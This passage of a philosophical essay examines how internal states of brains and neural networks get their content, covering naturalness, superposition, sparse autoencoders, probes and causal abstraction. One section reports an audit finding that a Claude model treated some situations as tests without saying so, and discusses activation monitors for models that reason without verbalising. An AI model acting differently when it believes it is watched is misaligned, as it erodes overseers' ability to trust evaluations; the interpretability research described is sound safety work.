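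Williams's third option is to measure eligibility relative to a chosen vocabulary, such as that of physics, chemistry and biology, or the interpreter's own language. R's content would then depend on whether we chose the vocabulary of botany or optics. Ordinary English would probably favour "tomato" because it has a single word for tomatoes and none for red, round things, but this seems a poor reason to attribute that content to a machine.

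Williams raises similar worries about using English as the standard. Suppose a community has a colour word that covers almost the same shades as "green", but shifted slightly towards blue. We may then wrongly interpret their word as meaning green. English also lacks words for the basic properties of a world made of some unfamiliar substance, although its inhabitants could presumably talk about them. Williams suggests removing words for meaning and belief from the list to avoid circularity. He would also remove words that rest on confusions, and add words for neighbouring shades and similar distinctions. He accepts that some arbitrariness remains even then, since whether "spork" names an eligible kind may depend on whether we start with the English of 1900 or 2000.

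In the 2011 paper, Williams says that whether such a list is acceptable depends on whether reference explains anything. Chemists would reject an arbitrary list as an account of valence because valence explains how atoms combine. If reference has a similar explanatory role, a list of whatever English speakers have words for is not good enough.

### Naturalness in what speakers mean

Chalmers argues that naturalness matters mainly because speakers already care about it. People who learn the chemistry judge that "gold" refers to the element, not to anything that is either gold or fool's gold. They don't require "Canberra" to refer to something natural. This suggests that being fairly natural is part of what they mean by "gold".

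On a stronger view, naturalness could override even the judgments of informed and careful speakers. "Europe" might then refer to a neat rectangle, and nearly everyone would be wrong about Europe's borders. Chalmers finds this unattractive, and the evidence for reference magnetism counts against it, since that evidence consists largely of speakers' judgments. But Putnam's argument shows that speakers' theories can't determine reference on their own. Chalmers therefore allows naturalness a limited independent role when people's dispositions don't settle reference or are irrational, as with quus. Facts about how the student *should* reason might settle reference in these cases instead.

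Frogs and sorters have no considered judgments about what they mean, so the larger role Chalmers gives to naturalness doesn't apply to them, and at most the limited role does.

### Whether consciousness has to supply the evidence

An interpretation that makes an agent reasonable has to start from the agent's evidence. Chalmers suspects that consciousness helps to fix the most basic contents, and Pautz (2021) argues for a similar view in *Consciousness Meets Lewisian Interpretation Theory*. Karl sees a rock flying towards his head and steps aside. His experience gives him a reason to believe that the rock is approaching. We would make him needlessly irrational if we said that he believes it is moving away, wants it to hit him, and expects his step to make it turn round. Robot Karl has roughly the same functional organisation but no conscious experience. Pautz thinks that many interpretations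 of the robot would be equally good, including some that differ about what its evidence is.

The obvious alternative is that the evidence comes from biological functions, a view Pautz attributes to Williams's 2020 book *The Metaphysics of Representation*. If Karl's brain state has the function of responding to red, round things, it gives him a reason to believe that one is there, and we don't need consciousness to explain why.

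Pautz objects by imagining a planet where every black object has a red object sealed inside it and every white object has a green one. A chemical process keeps the inner and outer colours correlated. Karl's visual state responds to the outer black in one way and to the inner red in a slightly different way. If such relations determine what he experiences, then either it is indeterminate whether he experiences black or red, which Pautz considers incoherent, or one relation matters and the other doesn't, for no good reason.

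The best reply is to separate evidence from experience. Karl's evidence could be indeterminate between black and red even though things look a definite way to him. Pautz acknowledges that Williams does not explicitly equate the two, but argues that they are too closely connected for one to be indeterminate while the other is definite. That is plausible for Karl, but a system without experience has no experience that could be indeterminate. For such a system, the case shows at most that some of its contents are less definite than ours.

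Consciousness would not remove the need for naturalness either. On Pautz's view, experience represents colours, shapes and movement, but not the property of being a tomato. To get from "red and round" to richer beliefs, Karl needs reasons that go beyond what he experiences, and Pautz assumes that these reasons favour green over grue.

### Explanation or classification

Williams compares two theorists, Sandy, who ranks interpretations by natural properties, and Cate, who ranks them by permuted versions of those properties, like "red" in the example of the three items. They disagree about what every word refers to but agree about when every sentence is true. Drawing on a 1975 argument by the philosopher Hartry Field, Williams suggests that if only the truth conditions of whole sentences matter to explanations of behaviour, the choice between Sandy's ranking and Cate's is a convention, like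 driving on the left. Sandy's convention is simpler, but Cate's would work equally well.

This makes Putnam's permutations less worrying, but it doesn't settle what R represents. "This is a tomato" and "this is a tomato before 2030 or a lemon from 2030" have different truth conditions, so we can't choose between them by convention in Field's sense.

Schwarz asks why, when assigning meanings to single words, we should prefer the most natural candidates to the second-most natural. We can ask the same about R. If we answer only that content is natural by definition, we haven't explained why anyone should care about content so defined. Weatherson's account suggests a better answer. Nobody could learn from experience if all the properties that fit it, such as the 256 that fit the sorter's record, were equally good for generalising. So to interpret an agent as learning, we must already treat some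 properties as better for generalising than others.

Weatherson leaves open what makes natural properties better suited to be contents. They may belong to clusters like Boyd's, which some mechanism keeps together, and natural contents would then help to explain why an agent's learning succeeds. Or humans may just happen to generalise in terms of these properties. In that case, natural contents would mainly reflect how we would have learned from the same evidence, which is close to Egan's view of content as a gloss. The difference matters most for agents that don't generalise as we do, such as a sorter that has learned to follow green stickers.

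## Which properties of an internal state carry content

The sorter's state R was easy to discuss because we assumed it was a single thing that is either on or off. In a real brain or network, we have to decide which aspect of the activity to treat as the state. When a tomato passes the camera, many numbers in the network change at once. We could pick one of them, their average, or a pattern across a hundred of them. Each choice gives a different vehicle, and these vehicles respond to different things.

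### Horse and hornet

Zalabardo imagines a person whose judgments are written words that drop into a box in her head. The word "horse" drops in when she judges that something is a horse, and "hornet" when she judges that something is a hornet. Suppose it is a law that only horses cause "horse" and only hornets cause "hornet". It is then also a law that horses and hornets cause words beginning with "hor". If every property of a word helped determine its content, both words would represent *horse or hornet*.

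This problem differs from the disjunction problem because it arises even when nothing ever causes the wrong word. A naturalness requirement would exclude "horse or hornet" as a content but, as with tomatoes and voltage spikes, it would leave two separate laws and no reason to prefer either. We need to limit which properties of the word can carry content. The whole spelling is the obvious choice here, but nothing in a brain marks where a word begins and ends.

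In *Double Disjunctivitis*, Mariano starts with horses and asks which words they cause. Horses usually cause "horse" but occasionally cause "cow". Horses therefore lawfully cause "horse" or "cow", so we could say that this disjunction of words represents horses. Cows also cause both words, so the disjunction would represent *horse or cow*. Asymmetric dependence doesn't help, because it compares the different causes of "horse" and so assumes that "horse" is the right vehicle. Fodor could add a mirror-image condition, that horses cause "cow" only because they cause "horse". Mariano replies that a neurological disease could leave someone unable to produce "horse" while horses still made them produce "cow".

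One vehicle can also contain another. Cowage is a plant, and when it causes someone to write "cowage", it also causes them to write the letters c-o-w. It would still do so even if cows never caused anyone to write those letters. Similar cases are common in neural networks, where one neuron normally takes part in many patterns, even though the spelling example looks contrived.

### Different neural states with the same content

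Zalabardo argues that we can't require every vehicle to be a single natural property of the brain. Imagine a speaker who uses the word "red" exactly as other people do. Neurologists then discover that dark red things cause one neural state in her, D, and light red things cause another, L, and that D and L have nothing in common that sets them apart from many other states. If only single neural properties could carry content, her word "red" would sometimes mean *dark red* and sometimes *light red*. That is hard to accept, since nobody could tell from her use of the word. The better vehicle is D-or-L, which is disjunctive in neural terms.

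We then need a reason to group D with L and not with some other state. We could group states that play the same role in her thinking, but no two states have exactly the same causes and effects, so we have to say which differences matter. If D makes her say "red" a little louder than L does, the difference shouldn't matter. But we shouldn't group two states that both make someone say "bank" if one is a response to rivers and the other to money-lenders. We can't justify grouping D with L by saying that shades of the represented colour cause both, because that assumes the content we are trying to explain. Zalabardo calls this the preemption problem. The facts we use to group neural states may already determine what the states represent, in which case the laws would play no part in determining it.

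Zalabardo presents this as a serious risk, not as a proof that the approach fails, and there may be a way round it. Suppose the speaker falls ill after eating dark red berries, and then avoids light red berries too, but not green ones. Her learning has carried over from D to L. By contrast, what she learns about river banks will not affect how she deals with money-lenders. We can observe this kind of transfer without knowing what any of the states represent. From it we can infer that D and L share a content, and the laws then determine which one.

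### Cat faces and car fronts

Researchers who study neural networks face the same choice of what to treat as the vehicle of content. A well-known neuron in an image model responds both to the faces of cats and to the fronts of cars. If the neuron by itself is a vehicle, its content seems to be *cat face or car front*, and it is correct when it responds to either. This disjunction looks arbitrary because, although the two may look somewhat alike in a picture, cars lack whatever explains why a cat has whiskers.

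Alternatively, the neuron may be the wrong vehicle. One pattern across many neurons may represent cat faces and another may represent car fronts, with this neuron belonging to both. Its activity would then be like the letters "hor", which appear in both "horse" and "hornet" but don't themselves stand for either animal.

The way later neurons use this one can help us decide whether the vehicle is the single neuron or a pattern across several. If they combine it with others in a way that separates cats from cars, the patterns are better vehicles. If nothing later in the network responds differently to cats and cars, there is no better vehicle than the neuron, and we should consider the disjunction or some visual property that cat faces and car fronts share as its content. We shouldn't reject the neuron merely because its content is unnatural. If we always changed the vehicle until the content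 looked natural, we would learn nothing about the network from finding natural contents.

### More features than neurons

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, explain how a network could develop neurons that each respond to unrelated inputs. They use "feature" to mean a property of the input, which the network represents as a direction in its activation space. A network with two neurons has room for only two directions at right angles, but it can represent more features if the directions overlap. They call this superposition.

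Suppose the sorter has to track five kinds of item with two neurons. We can give each kind its own direction, with the five directions 72° apart around a circle. We measure how strongly an activation points in the tomato direction by multiplying each neuron's value by the matching component of that direction and adding the results.

| On the belt | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Reading for "tomato" | Reading for "lemon" |
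|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| Lemon | −0.45 | 0.89 | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| Pepper | −0.99 | −0.16 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Ball | −0.16 | −0.99 | −0.81 | −0.81 |
| Stone | 0.89 | −0.45 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| Tomato and pepper together | −0.28 | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.62 |

Neuron 1 is positive for tomatoes and stones, and neuron 2 for tomatoes and lemons, so each looks like a detector of an arbitrary disjunction. The directions match individual items better. If the network subtracts 0.31 from every reading and replaces negative results with zero, an item presented alone leaves only its own reading above zero. However, as the last row shows, a tomato and a pepper together produce the same activation as a weak lemon.

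The arrangement therefore works only if items rarely appear together. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to store five features in two dimensions and varied how often each feature was absent. When features were usually present, the networks stored the two most important ones at right angles and ignored the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the networks stored four features in two opposite pairs. At 90%, they stored all five in a pentagon like the one in the example.

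The theory needs a notion of feature that excludes arbitrary mixtures. Elhage and colleagues reject counting any function of the input as a feature, because "cat" and "car" are features while "cat plus car" seems to be a mixture of them. They also reject defining features as whatever humans can understand, because a network might discover a chemical structure that nobody yet understands. They tentatively define features as properties to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron, and they admit that this definition is slightly circular. It is in effect a naturalness requirement that relies on the behaviour of a hypothetical larger network instead of human judgment.

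Nick Cammarata, who worked on the early studies of such neurons, now rejects superposition as their explanation. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* offers the working hypothesis that most neurons are good vehicles for content as they are. The circuit originally cited as evidence for superposition seemed to spread information about cars across neurons for dogs, for later neurons to recombine. Cammarata reports that no later neuron uses that combination. After ordinary design improvements to the same image model, InceptionV1, 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. In the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of cases have one main job, 7% have two related jobs and 2–4% remain unexplained.

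On this account, an apparently disjunctive neuron often has a history that connects its triggers. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would call the combination arbitrary. The percentages are less decisive than they look because, as Cammarata acknowledges, they depend on how many weak activations we count and on what we regard as "one thing". Deciding what counts as one thing involves a judgment about which properties are natural.

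### Searching for better vehicles

If superposition is common, researchers need a way to find the directions. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to rebuild the activations of the first from a long list of directions while using only a few at a time. If *x* is an activation, *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on are the directions, and *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on are the amounts of each, none of them negative, training typically tries to minimise

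‖*x* − (*a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + …)‖² + λ(*a*₁ + *a*₂ + …).

The first part measures how badly the reconstruction fits, and the second penalises heavy use of the directions, with strength λ. The penalty is based on a guess that only a few features are present at once, and the description is wrong when that guess is wrong. For example, an autoencoder that had found all five directions in the example could rebuild the activation for a tomato and a pepper perfectly in two ways, as one unit of tomato plus one of pepper or as 0.62 units of lemon. It would use the lemon direction, because the penalty would be 0.62λ instead of 2λ.

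Some researchers hoped that sparse autoencoders would find a unique and complete list of basic units. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) give evidence against this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. By combining units from autoencoders of different sizes, they found that the lists were incomplete. They also trained a second autoencoder on the directions found by the first, and many of the first one's directions turned out to be combinations of directions from a smaller autoencoder. Paulo and Belrose state another difficulty in the title of a 2025 paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reported hidden redundancy in the units. It also reported that single units had unrelated triggers, the fault that autoencoders were supposed to remove.

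A unit can also correlate with an interpretable property of the input but have little effect on the network's computation, as in the experiments on formal languages that Pierucci and colleagues cite.

The method can still be useful despite these results. Leask and colleagues recommend either looking for different methods or choosing the autoencoder's size to suit the task. Someone who studies a cannery may want one unit for tomatoes, while a plant breeder may want one for each variety. But if the list of vehicles depends on the investigator's purpose, we can't determine the contents of a network's states just by running an autoencoder and labelling its units.

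### What decoding can show

Researchers often choose a property first, then train a probe to read it from the activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations carry information about the property. But they don't necessarily represent it, because the probe may have done most of the computation needed to extract it.

In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed the control task, a check for whether a probe has memorised its labels. They gave each word an arbitrary label, the same one wherever the word appeared, and trained a probe to predict the labels. The language model could not have learned labels that the researchers had just made up, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised which word goes with which label. In a hypothetical example, a large probe identifies nouns and verbs with 97% accuracy and predicts the arbitrary labels with 93%, while a small one scores 96% and 70%.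 The small probe gives better evidence that the model distinguishes nouns from verbs, although it is slightly less accurate.

A small probe can still read properties that the network never uses. The exclusive "or" (XOR) of two properties is present when exactly one of them is. Let *a* be 1 for a tomato and 0 for a lemon, and let *b* be 1 before 2030 and 0 afterwards. The XOR of *a* and *b* is then present for lemons before 2030 and tomatoes afterwards. Our dated property is present in the other two cases, tomatoes before 2030 and lemons afterwards, so a probe that can read the XOR can also read the dated property by reversing its answer.

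Suppose the activations contain only *a* and *b*, each in its own direction. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and compares the total with a threshold. Such a probe can't detect the XOR of *a* and *b*. For any weights, the two totals when the XOR is true have the same sum as the two totals when it is false, so the first two can't both be above the threshold while the other two are both below it.

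Now add a neuron, *n*, that responds only to tomatoes before 2030. The formula *a* + *b* − 2*n* gives the XOR exactly:

| Item | *a* | *b* | *n* | *a* + *b* − 2*n* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato before 2030 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Tomato later | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Lemon before 2030 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Lemon later | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A linear probe can read the XOR of two features (whether exactly one of them is present) even if nothing in the network computes that XOR or responds to it. Networks contain many neurons that react to combinations of features, so we should expect linear probes to read many arbitrary properties. Samuel Marks reported in 2024 that linear probes could read XORs of unrelated features from large language models. If a model represented every property that a probe could decode from it, these models would represent properties much like *grue*.

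### Changing the state instead of reading it

Changing a state and watching what happens gives stronger evidence. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, develop this idea with a task that psychologists give to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both contain matching objects or neither does. A simple algorithm for the task checks whether the objects in each pair match, then compares the two answers.

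To test whether a network implements this algorithm, researchers run the network on one input and replace the part of its activity that supposedly carries "the second pair matches" with the corresponding part from another input. If the network implements the algorithm, its output should change exactly when the algorithm's output would. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if researchers can match its variables to parts of the network so that all such changes have corresponding effects in both. Geiger and colleagues report that a trained network failed this test when they matched the variables to groups of neurons, but passed after they rotated the activation space, which means describing the same activity with a different set of directions.

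Whether a circuit counts as implementing an algorithm can depend on how much redescription we allow. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit with two internal parts. One computes whether the first pair of objects matches, and the other computes the final answer directly from all four objects. No part computes whether the second pair matches, but we can infer it, because the second pair matches exactly when the two parts give the same output. We can also "set" this value to yes by rewiring the second part to copy the first. With enough freedom to redescribe and rewire, the circuit counts as implementing the simple algorithm, even though it has no separate step for the second pair.

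Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a far more general result. If we allow any reversible map between a network's activations and an algorithm's variables, we can match any network to any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. The main assumptions are that different inputs produce different activations in the hidden layers, and that for each possible output, every hidden layer has some activation that produces it. The network must also give the same answers as the algorithm and be large enough to accommodate it.

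We can see roughly why from the assumptions. If every input leaves a different trace, an unrestricted map can work like a lookup table that assigns each trace whatever values the algorithm requires. When an experimenter changes one of those values, the map can select another activation that produces the required output.

The experiments by Sutter and colleagues go beyond the theorem, since some of the networks could not do the task. One task was to complete sentences such as "When Ann and Bob went to the shop, Bob gave the bag to" with the right name. The researchers used non-linear maps to match an algorithm for this task to untrained language models, and the models' outputs changed as the algorithm predicted in 100% of the tested swaps. In simpler untrained networks, the figure was above 80% on other tasks. These networks had learned nothing, so the apparent structure must have come largely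 from the maps. As training went on, however, simpler maps were enough for a perfect match, so the complexity of the map may be evidence about what a network has learned, even when a perfect match is not.

### Information, use and error

Jacqueline Harding proposed three conditions in 2023 for saying that a state represents a property in a network that performs some task, which Geiger and colleagues summarise:

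- The state carries information about the property.
- The network uses that information to perform the task.
- The state can misrepresent the property.

The condition that the network use the property excludes the arbitrary labels of a control task and an XOR that only the probe computes. But we test for use by intervening, so the condition must limit which interventions count. If we may rewire the network or choose any map, almost every property will pass.

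The condition about error brings back the disjunction problem. Suppose a network almost implements the simple matching algorithm, but treats one pair of different objects as a match. We would like to say that it misrepresents that pair, but another algorithm, with the exception built in, fits the network perfectly and involves no mistake. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the simpler algorithm may still explain more, for example because the larger system corrects the exceptional response or because simple algorithms tend to predict better. These are good reasons, but they favor a natural description over a more accurate one. Harding's conditions therefore leave room for a naturalness requirement and do not replace it.

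The most common limit on maps is linearity. Elhage and colleagues give a reason for it other than convenience. A layer of a network usually begins with a linear step, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a feature directly if the feature has its own direction. A linear probe therefore picks out roughly what the network itself could easily pick out. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) shows that the limit can be too strict. Some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and some recurrent networks represent a symbol's position in a sequence by the size of an activation vector, in nested rings. Requiring a single direction for each property would exclude these representations.

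A better limit would depend on how the particular system works. Geiger and colleagues recommend vehicles that are "native" to the system, and they test for this with new cases. Suppose a child has learned the matching task with shapes and faces. If part of the child's brain really represents sameness, it should respond correctly when the experimenter switches to arrows. Geiger and colleagues also report a study in which researchers used linear maps to locate variables in a model, and those variables helped predict how the model would handle new versions of a task. A lookup table built from the old cases doesn't help with such predictions. They still accept that a network implements an algorithm under an unrestricted map, but they don't think every such claim explains much.

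### Unfamiliar distinctions and arbitrary ones

Pierucci and colleagues argue that language models may represent distinctions for which humans have no adequate concept. Part of their argument is mathematical. There are only countably many finite descriptions, so we could put them all in one numbered list. If a network had infinitely many possible states, those states would have too many properties to list this way, so most of the properties would have no description. But this gives little reason to expect a network to use any of the properties without descriptions, since almost all of them are arbitrary divisions of the states. They acknowledge that only experiments can show which ones a trained model uses.

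Pierucci and colleagues make a stronger point about method. Most probes need labels that people supply, so they find familiar properties or nothing. Pierucci and colleagues propose starting from the model and looking for structures that recur, have specific effects when researchers alter them, and are hard to describe in any stable way. They imagine a feature that is active for a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music, an exception that changes how a legal rule applies, and a late step that changes the result of a computer program. The description "an expectation that turns out wrong" fits these cases only roughly.

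A property can be unfamiliar without being arbitrary. Pierucci and colleagues mention a neural network's map of odours that also predicts how distantly related animals respond to smells in their receptors, brains and behaviour. People have few words for the positions on this map, but it clearly groups odours in a way that matters for causation and prediction. An arbitrary property can also be made entirely of familiar parts, as *tomato before 2030 or lemon from 2030* is.

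A network trained on records of Othello games is an actual case in which the unexpected description was better. According to Lee and colleagues, linear probes of the network could tell black discs from white ones with only 62–75% accuracy. Accuracy reached 99% when the probes instead tested whether a disc was "mine", meaning that it belonged to the player about to move. "Mine" means black when Black is to move and white when White is to move, so it has the same form as "grue", with the turn in place of the date. But "mine" is not arbitrary, because the legal moves depend on which discs are the player's own, whatever their colour. Researchers who had tried only black and white might have concluded that the network had no clear record of the board.

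Unfamiliarity can also be a sign that we have chosen the wrong vehicle. A direction halfway between "cat" and "car" could recur and have reliable effects only because it contains some of each. Before we credit a network with an alien concept, we need to check that its later layers use the structure as a unit, rather than just responding separately to its familiar parts.

### Translating activations into text

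Some recent tools describe activations directly in words instead of listing features. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues train two copies of a language model together. One turns an activation into a written description, the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone, and training rewards closer matches. In an audit of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, such descriptions indicated that the model was treating some situations as tests without mentioning this in its output. Independent methods supported these findings.

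A false description can still allow accurate reconstruction. Suppose the first copy wrote "lemon" for every activation that represents a tomato and "tomato" for every one that represents a lemon, and the second copy learned to reverse the swap. The reconstructions would be just as accurate. This is a practical case of Putnam's permutation argument. The swap is unlikely because both copies start out using English words in the ordinary way, not because training rewards them for doing so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that training does not explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful or even interpretable, but they found that the descriptions became more informative as training continued.

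The method also assumes that a phrase can express what an activation represents. When humans have no concept for a distinction, the best available phrase might name a familiar property that only partly overlaps with it. A related tool, the J-lens, reads out words for the concepts a model represents at a given layer. In *Circuits Updates* (2026), Ayonrinde and Lindsey describe an improved version that filters out spurious words but still uses a single linear map for each layer. This version therefore relies on the contents being linearly readable and close to the meanings of individual words.

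In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey explains that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to decompose models completely and towards work that can help with safety sooner. One reason is that newer models do more of their thinking without putting it into words. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey therefore sees a growing need to improve and test monitors that inspect activations directly. A monitor can give useful warnings even if we don't know whether a state represents *this is a test* or *this looks like a test*. But when a real situation merely resembles a test, the state is mistaken only if it represents the first, and we cannot tell from a good reconstruction of the activation which content it has.

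## Whether trained networks track natural properties

Attributing natural contents to a network is easier to justify if learning tends to produce states that respond to natural properties. If it doesn't, a preference for natural contents may only reflect how people happen to classify things. Whether learning tends to produce such states depends on how the learner works and what it learns from.

### A cortex that copies clusters

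Dan Ryder proposes that the cortex has the function of modelling property clusters like those Boyd described. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* compares the cortex to a machine that makes a mould of any object and turns out a small plastic copy. What a copy represents depends on which object was its template and on what the machine is designed to copy. A white plastic copy of a brown hat doesn't misrepresent the hat's colour, because the machine is designed to copy only shapes.

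On Ryder's theory, known as SINBAD, the cortex copies regularities instead of shapes, much as the gears in a mechanical model of the solar system copy the motions of the planets. The important regularities are clusters of properties. The properties of water occur together because of its chemical structure, those of cats because of their shared ancestry, and those of screwdrivers partly because screwdrivers have a specific function. Each property in a cluster carries information about the others, so Ryder calls such a kind a "source of mutual information". Learning tunes cells in the cortex to these sources. Roughly, different branches of a cell receive different signals and adjust until their outputs agree. If one branch responds to a colour and another to a smell, their outputs will agree reliably only if something in the environment keeps that colour and that smell together.

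If the sorter's state R had formed in this way, its template would be the tomato cluster, and a badly lit red ball would cause an error. The dated property is not a cluster, so it could not be a template. On this account, naturalness is part of the cortex's function instead of a separate rule about content. Ryder, in *On thinking of kinds*, offers this sort of strategy as a remedy for theories of content that, in his view, have done poorly at explaining how we represent kinds.

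Usher (2004), in *Comment on Ryder's SINBAD Neurosemantics*, credits the theory with an explicit mechanism by which the cortex could develop detectors for the sources of correlations, but argues that the theory can explain misrepresentation without appealing to biological functions. If that is right, the proposal might extend to artificial systems that learn in the same way. Most artificial networks instead learn by reducing their errors on some task. If every tomato had a green sticker, detecting the sticker would reduce the sorter's errors as effectively as detecting the whole cluster of tomato properties.

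### The preference for simple functions

Artificial networks do have a general bias of another kind, towards simple functions. *Do Quantum Neural Networks have Simplicity Bias?* (2024) summarises experiments in which researchers gave untrained networks random weights and found that the yes-or-no functions they computed tended to be simple. The title of a related paper, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023), likens this bias to the rule of preferring simple hypotheses.

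A single artificial neuron with random weights is more likely to compute some functions than others. Suppose it has two inputs, one for the fruit (+1 for a tomato, −1 for a lemon) and one for the date (+1 before 2030, −1 from 2030 on). The neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds a constant, and turns on if the total is positive. We choose both weights and the constant at random from the same bell curve. Each function that needs at most one input, such as "tomato", then has a probability of about 10.8%, compared with 6.25% if all 16 possible functions of the two inputs were equally likely. Each function that combines both inputs with "and" or "or", such as "tomato and before 2030", has a probability of about 4.4%. "Tomato before 2030 or lemon from 2030" has a probability of zero, because no single neuron can compute it.

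Now suppose we keep only the neurons that fit the training data, which means they activate for tomatoes but not for lemons before 2030. The first column shows how they respond from 2030 on. For the second column, we replace the fruit input with one that is +1 for tomons (tomatoes before 2030 and lemons from then on) and −1 for everything else.

| What the neuron keeps from 2030 | Inputs: fruit and date | Inputs: tomon or not, and date |
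|---|---|---|
| Tomatoes only | 55% | 0% |
| Lemons only | 0% | 55% |
| Both | 22% | 22% |
| Neither | 22% | 22% |

The neuron is biased towards functions that are simple in terms of its inputs, so which functions it favours depends on what those inputs are, just as whether green or grue is simpler depends on which words are basic. However, we can't choose a network's inputs as freely as Goodman chose his words. An ordinary camera responds to light the same way every year, while a sensor for tomons would need a clock and a way to reverse its signal in 2030. The physics of sensors therefore makes it somewhat easier for networks to track properties such as colour.

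A bias towards simple functions is less help in learning "tomato", which is a complicated function of the pixels. "Has a green sticker" may be much simpler, though it is less natural. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) points out that this bias helps a network generalise only if the functions behind the data are simple in a similar sense, and that it will probably do harm when the data are closer to random. Real data often have the right structure. Images of a single handwritten digit, for example, vary in only about 7 to 13 effective dimensions, although a standard image has 784 pixels. So the bias leads a network to natural properties when those are also simple for the network, and away from them when a simpler substitute fits the training data.

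### Rotated factors

In research on disentangled representations, a network sees unlabelled images and is supposed to develop a separate internal variable for each factor behind them, such as the size or colour of an object. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that data alone cannot ensure this, so even a large amount of data may not make up for a network's biases.

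Consider photographs of tomatoes whose ripeness, *u*, and size, *v*, vary independently, each following a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. We can define two new variables:

*s* = (*u* + *v*)/√2 and *t* = (*u* − *v*)/√2.

This change of variables rotates the axes by 45° and reverses one of them. The new variables are also independent and follow the same bell curve. Choosing *s* and *t* at random and calculating ripeness and size from them would therefore produce the same photographs, equally often, as choosing *u* and *v* at random. But a change in ripeness alone changes both *s* and *t*. A network that had learned *s* and *t* would have mixed the two factors completely, and we could not detect this from any number of photographs.

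Rotation alone preserves the distribution only in special cases, such as when the factors follow a bell curve. For other independent, continuous factors, we can stretch each one until it follows a bell curve, rotate, and then reverse the stretching. Locatello and colleagues prove that any two or more such factors have infinitely many alternative sets of variables with the same distribution, in which every new variable depends on every old one.

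Solving the equations for the original factors gives *u* = (*s* + *t*)/√2 and *v* = (*s* − *t*)/√2. These are the same formulas with the letters exchanged. Someone who started from *s* and *t* would see ripeness as the mixture, just as a speaker of the grue language sees "green" as the disjunctive word.

Locatello and colleagues conclude that a learner needs built-in assumptions about both its models and its data. They trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods, six settings for each method, 50 random starts and seven sets of images. The settings and the random start seemed to matter more than the method. They found no reliable way to identify good models without labels for the true factors.

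### Changing the factors

Researchers in causal representation learning try to break the symmetry by using data from several environments in which something has changed the underlying factors. Suppose a second greenhouse has uneven heating, so that ripeness varies twice as much while size varies as before. Ripeness and size are still independent there, but *s* and *t* now have a correlation of 0.6. A learner that looks for variables that are independent in both greenhouses will therefore choose ripeness and size.

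*Concept Modulation Models* (2026) surveys this research, including proofs that learners can recover factors without being told which one an intervention changed. Some ambiguity remains, typically about the order and scale of the factors.

The number of environments needed is a practical obstacle. If each intervention changes a single factor, the known lower bounds on that number grow in proportion to the number of factors. *Beyond identifiability* (2026) studies interventions on several factors at once in a linear causal model, and finds that fewer environments can be enough in principle. This is possible because ten environments allow 2^10 = 1,024 patterns of changing a factor or leaving it alone, so about a thousand factors could each have a different pattern. The paper also covers what a learner can estimate from a limited sample, whereas many earlier proofs assumed unlimited data.

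These methods rely on an assumption about which interventions occur. Someone who treats *s* and *t* as basic could say that the heating changed the relation between them, and ask why we should prefer variables whose relation stays the same. The best answer is that heaters affect ripeness without affecting size, which makes ripeness and size better variables for prediction and control. This causal fact is close to what we mean by calling a property natural. However, as with varied training, no data from before 2030 can rule out the dated property.

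### Patterns that people cannot see

Ordinary training sets contain few controlled changes of this kind, and networks trained on them can come to rely on properties that people never notice. The evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to mislead a network. In a case that Cameron Buckner discusses, a change too small for people to see made a network label a panda as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

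Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that networks misclassify adversarial examples because they respond to patterns that really do help to predict the right answer. Many researchers had attributed these mistakes to noise in the training data. By a "feature" the paper means a function that assigns a number to each image, so its features are properties of the input, not parts of the network. Suppose there are two classes, labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, and we adjust a feature *f* so that its average is zero. The feature is useful if the average of *y* × *f*(*x*) is above zero. It is robust if that average stays above zero even when an adversary makes the most damaging small change to each image, so a feature can be useful without being robust.

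The main experiment had four steps:

1. Train an ordinary network on correctly labelled photographs.
2. Take a photograph, say of a dog, and alter it imperceptibly until the network classifies it as another kind of thing, say a cat.
3. Label the altered photograph "cat", although people still see a dog, and do the same kind of thing to the whole training set.
4. Train a new network on the altered photographs, then test it on ordinary ones with correct labels.

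In one version, the researchers chose the new labels at random, so what a photograph visibly showed was almost useless for predicting its label. In the other, they gave each class a fixed wrong label. If all dogs were labeled "cat", a network that relied on what people can see would call dogs cats in the final test. The table gives the accuracy on ordinary photographs for two standard image collections.

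| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
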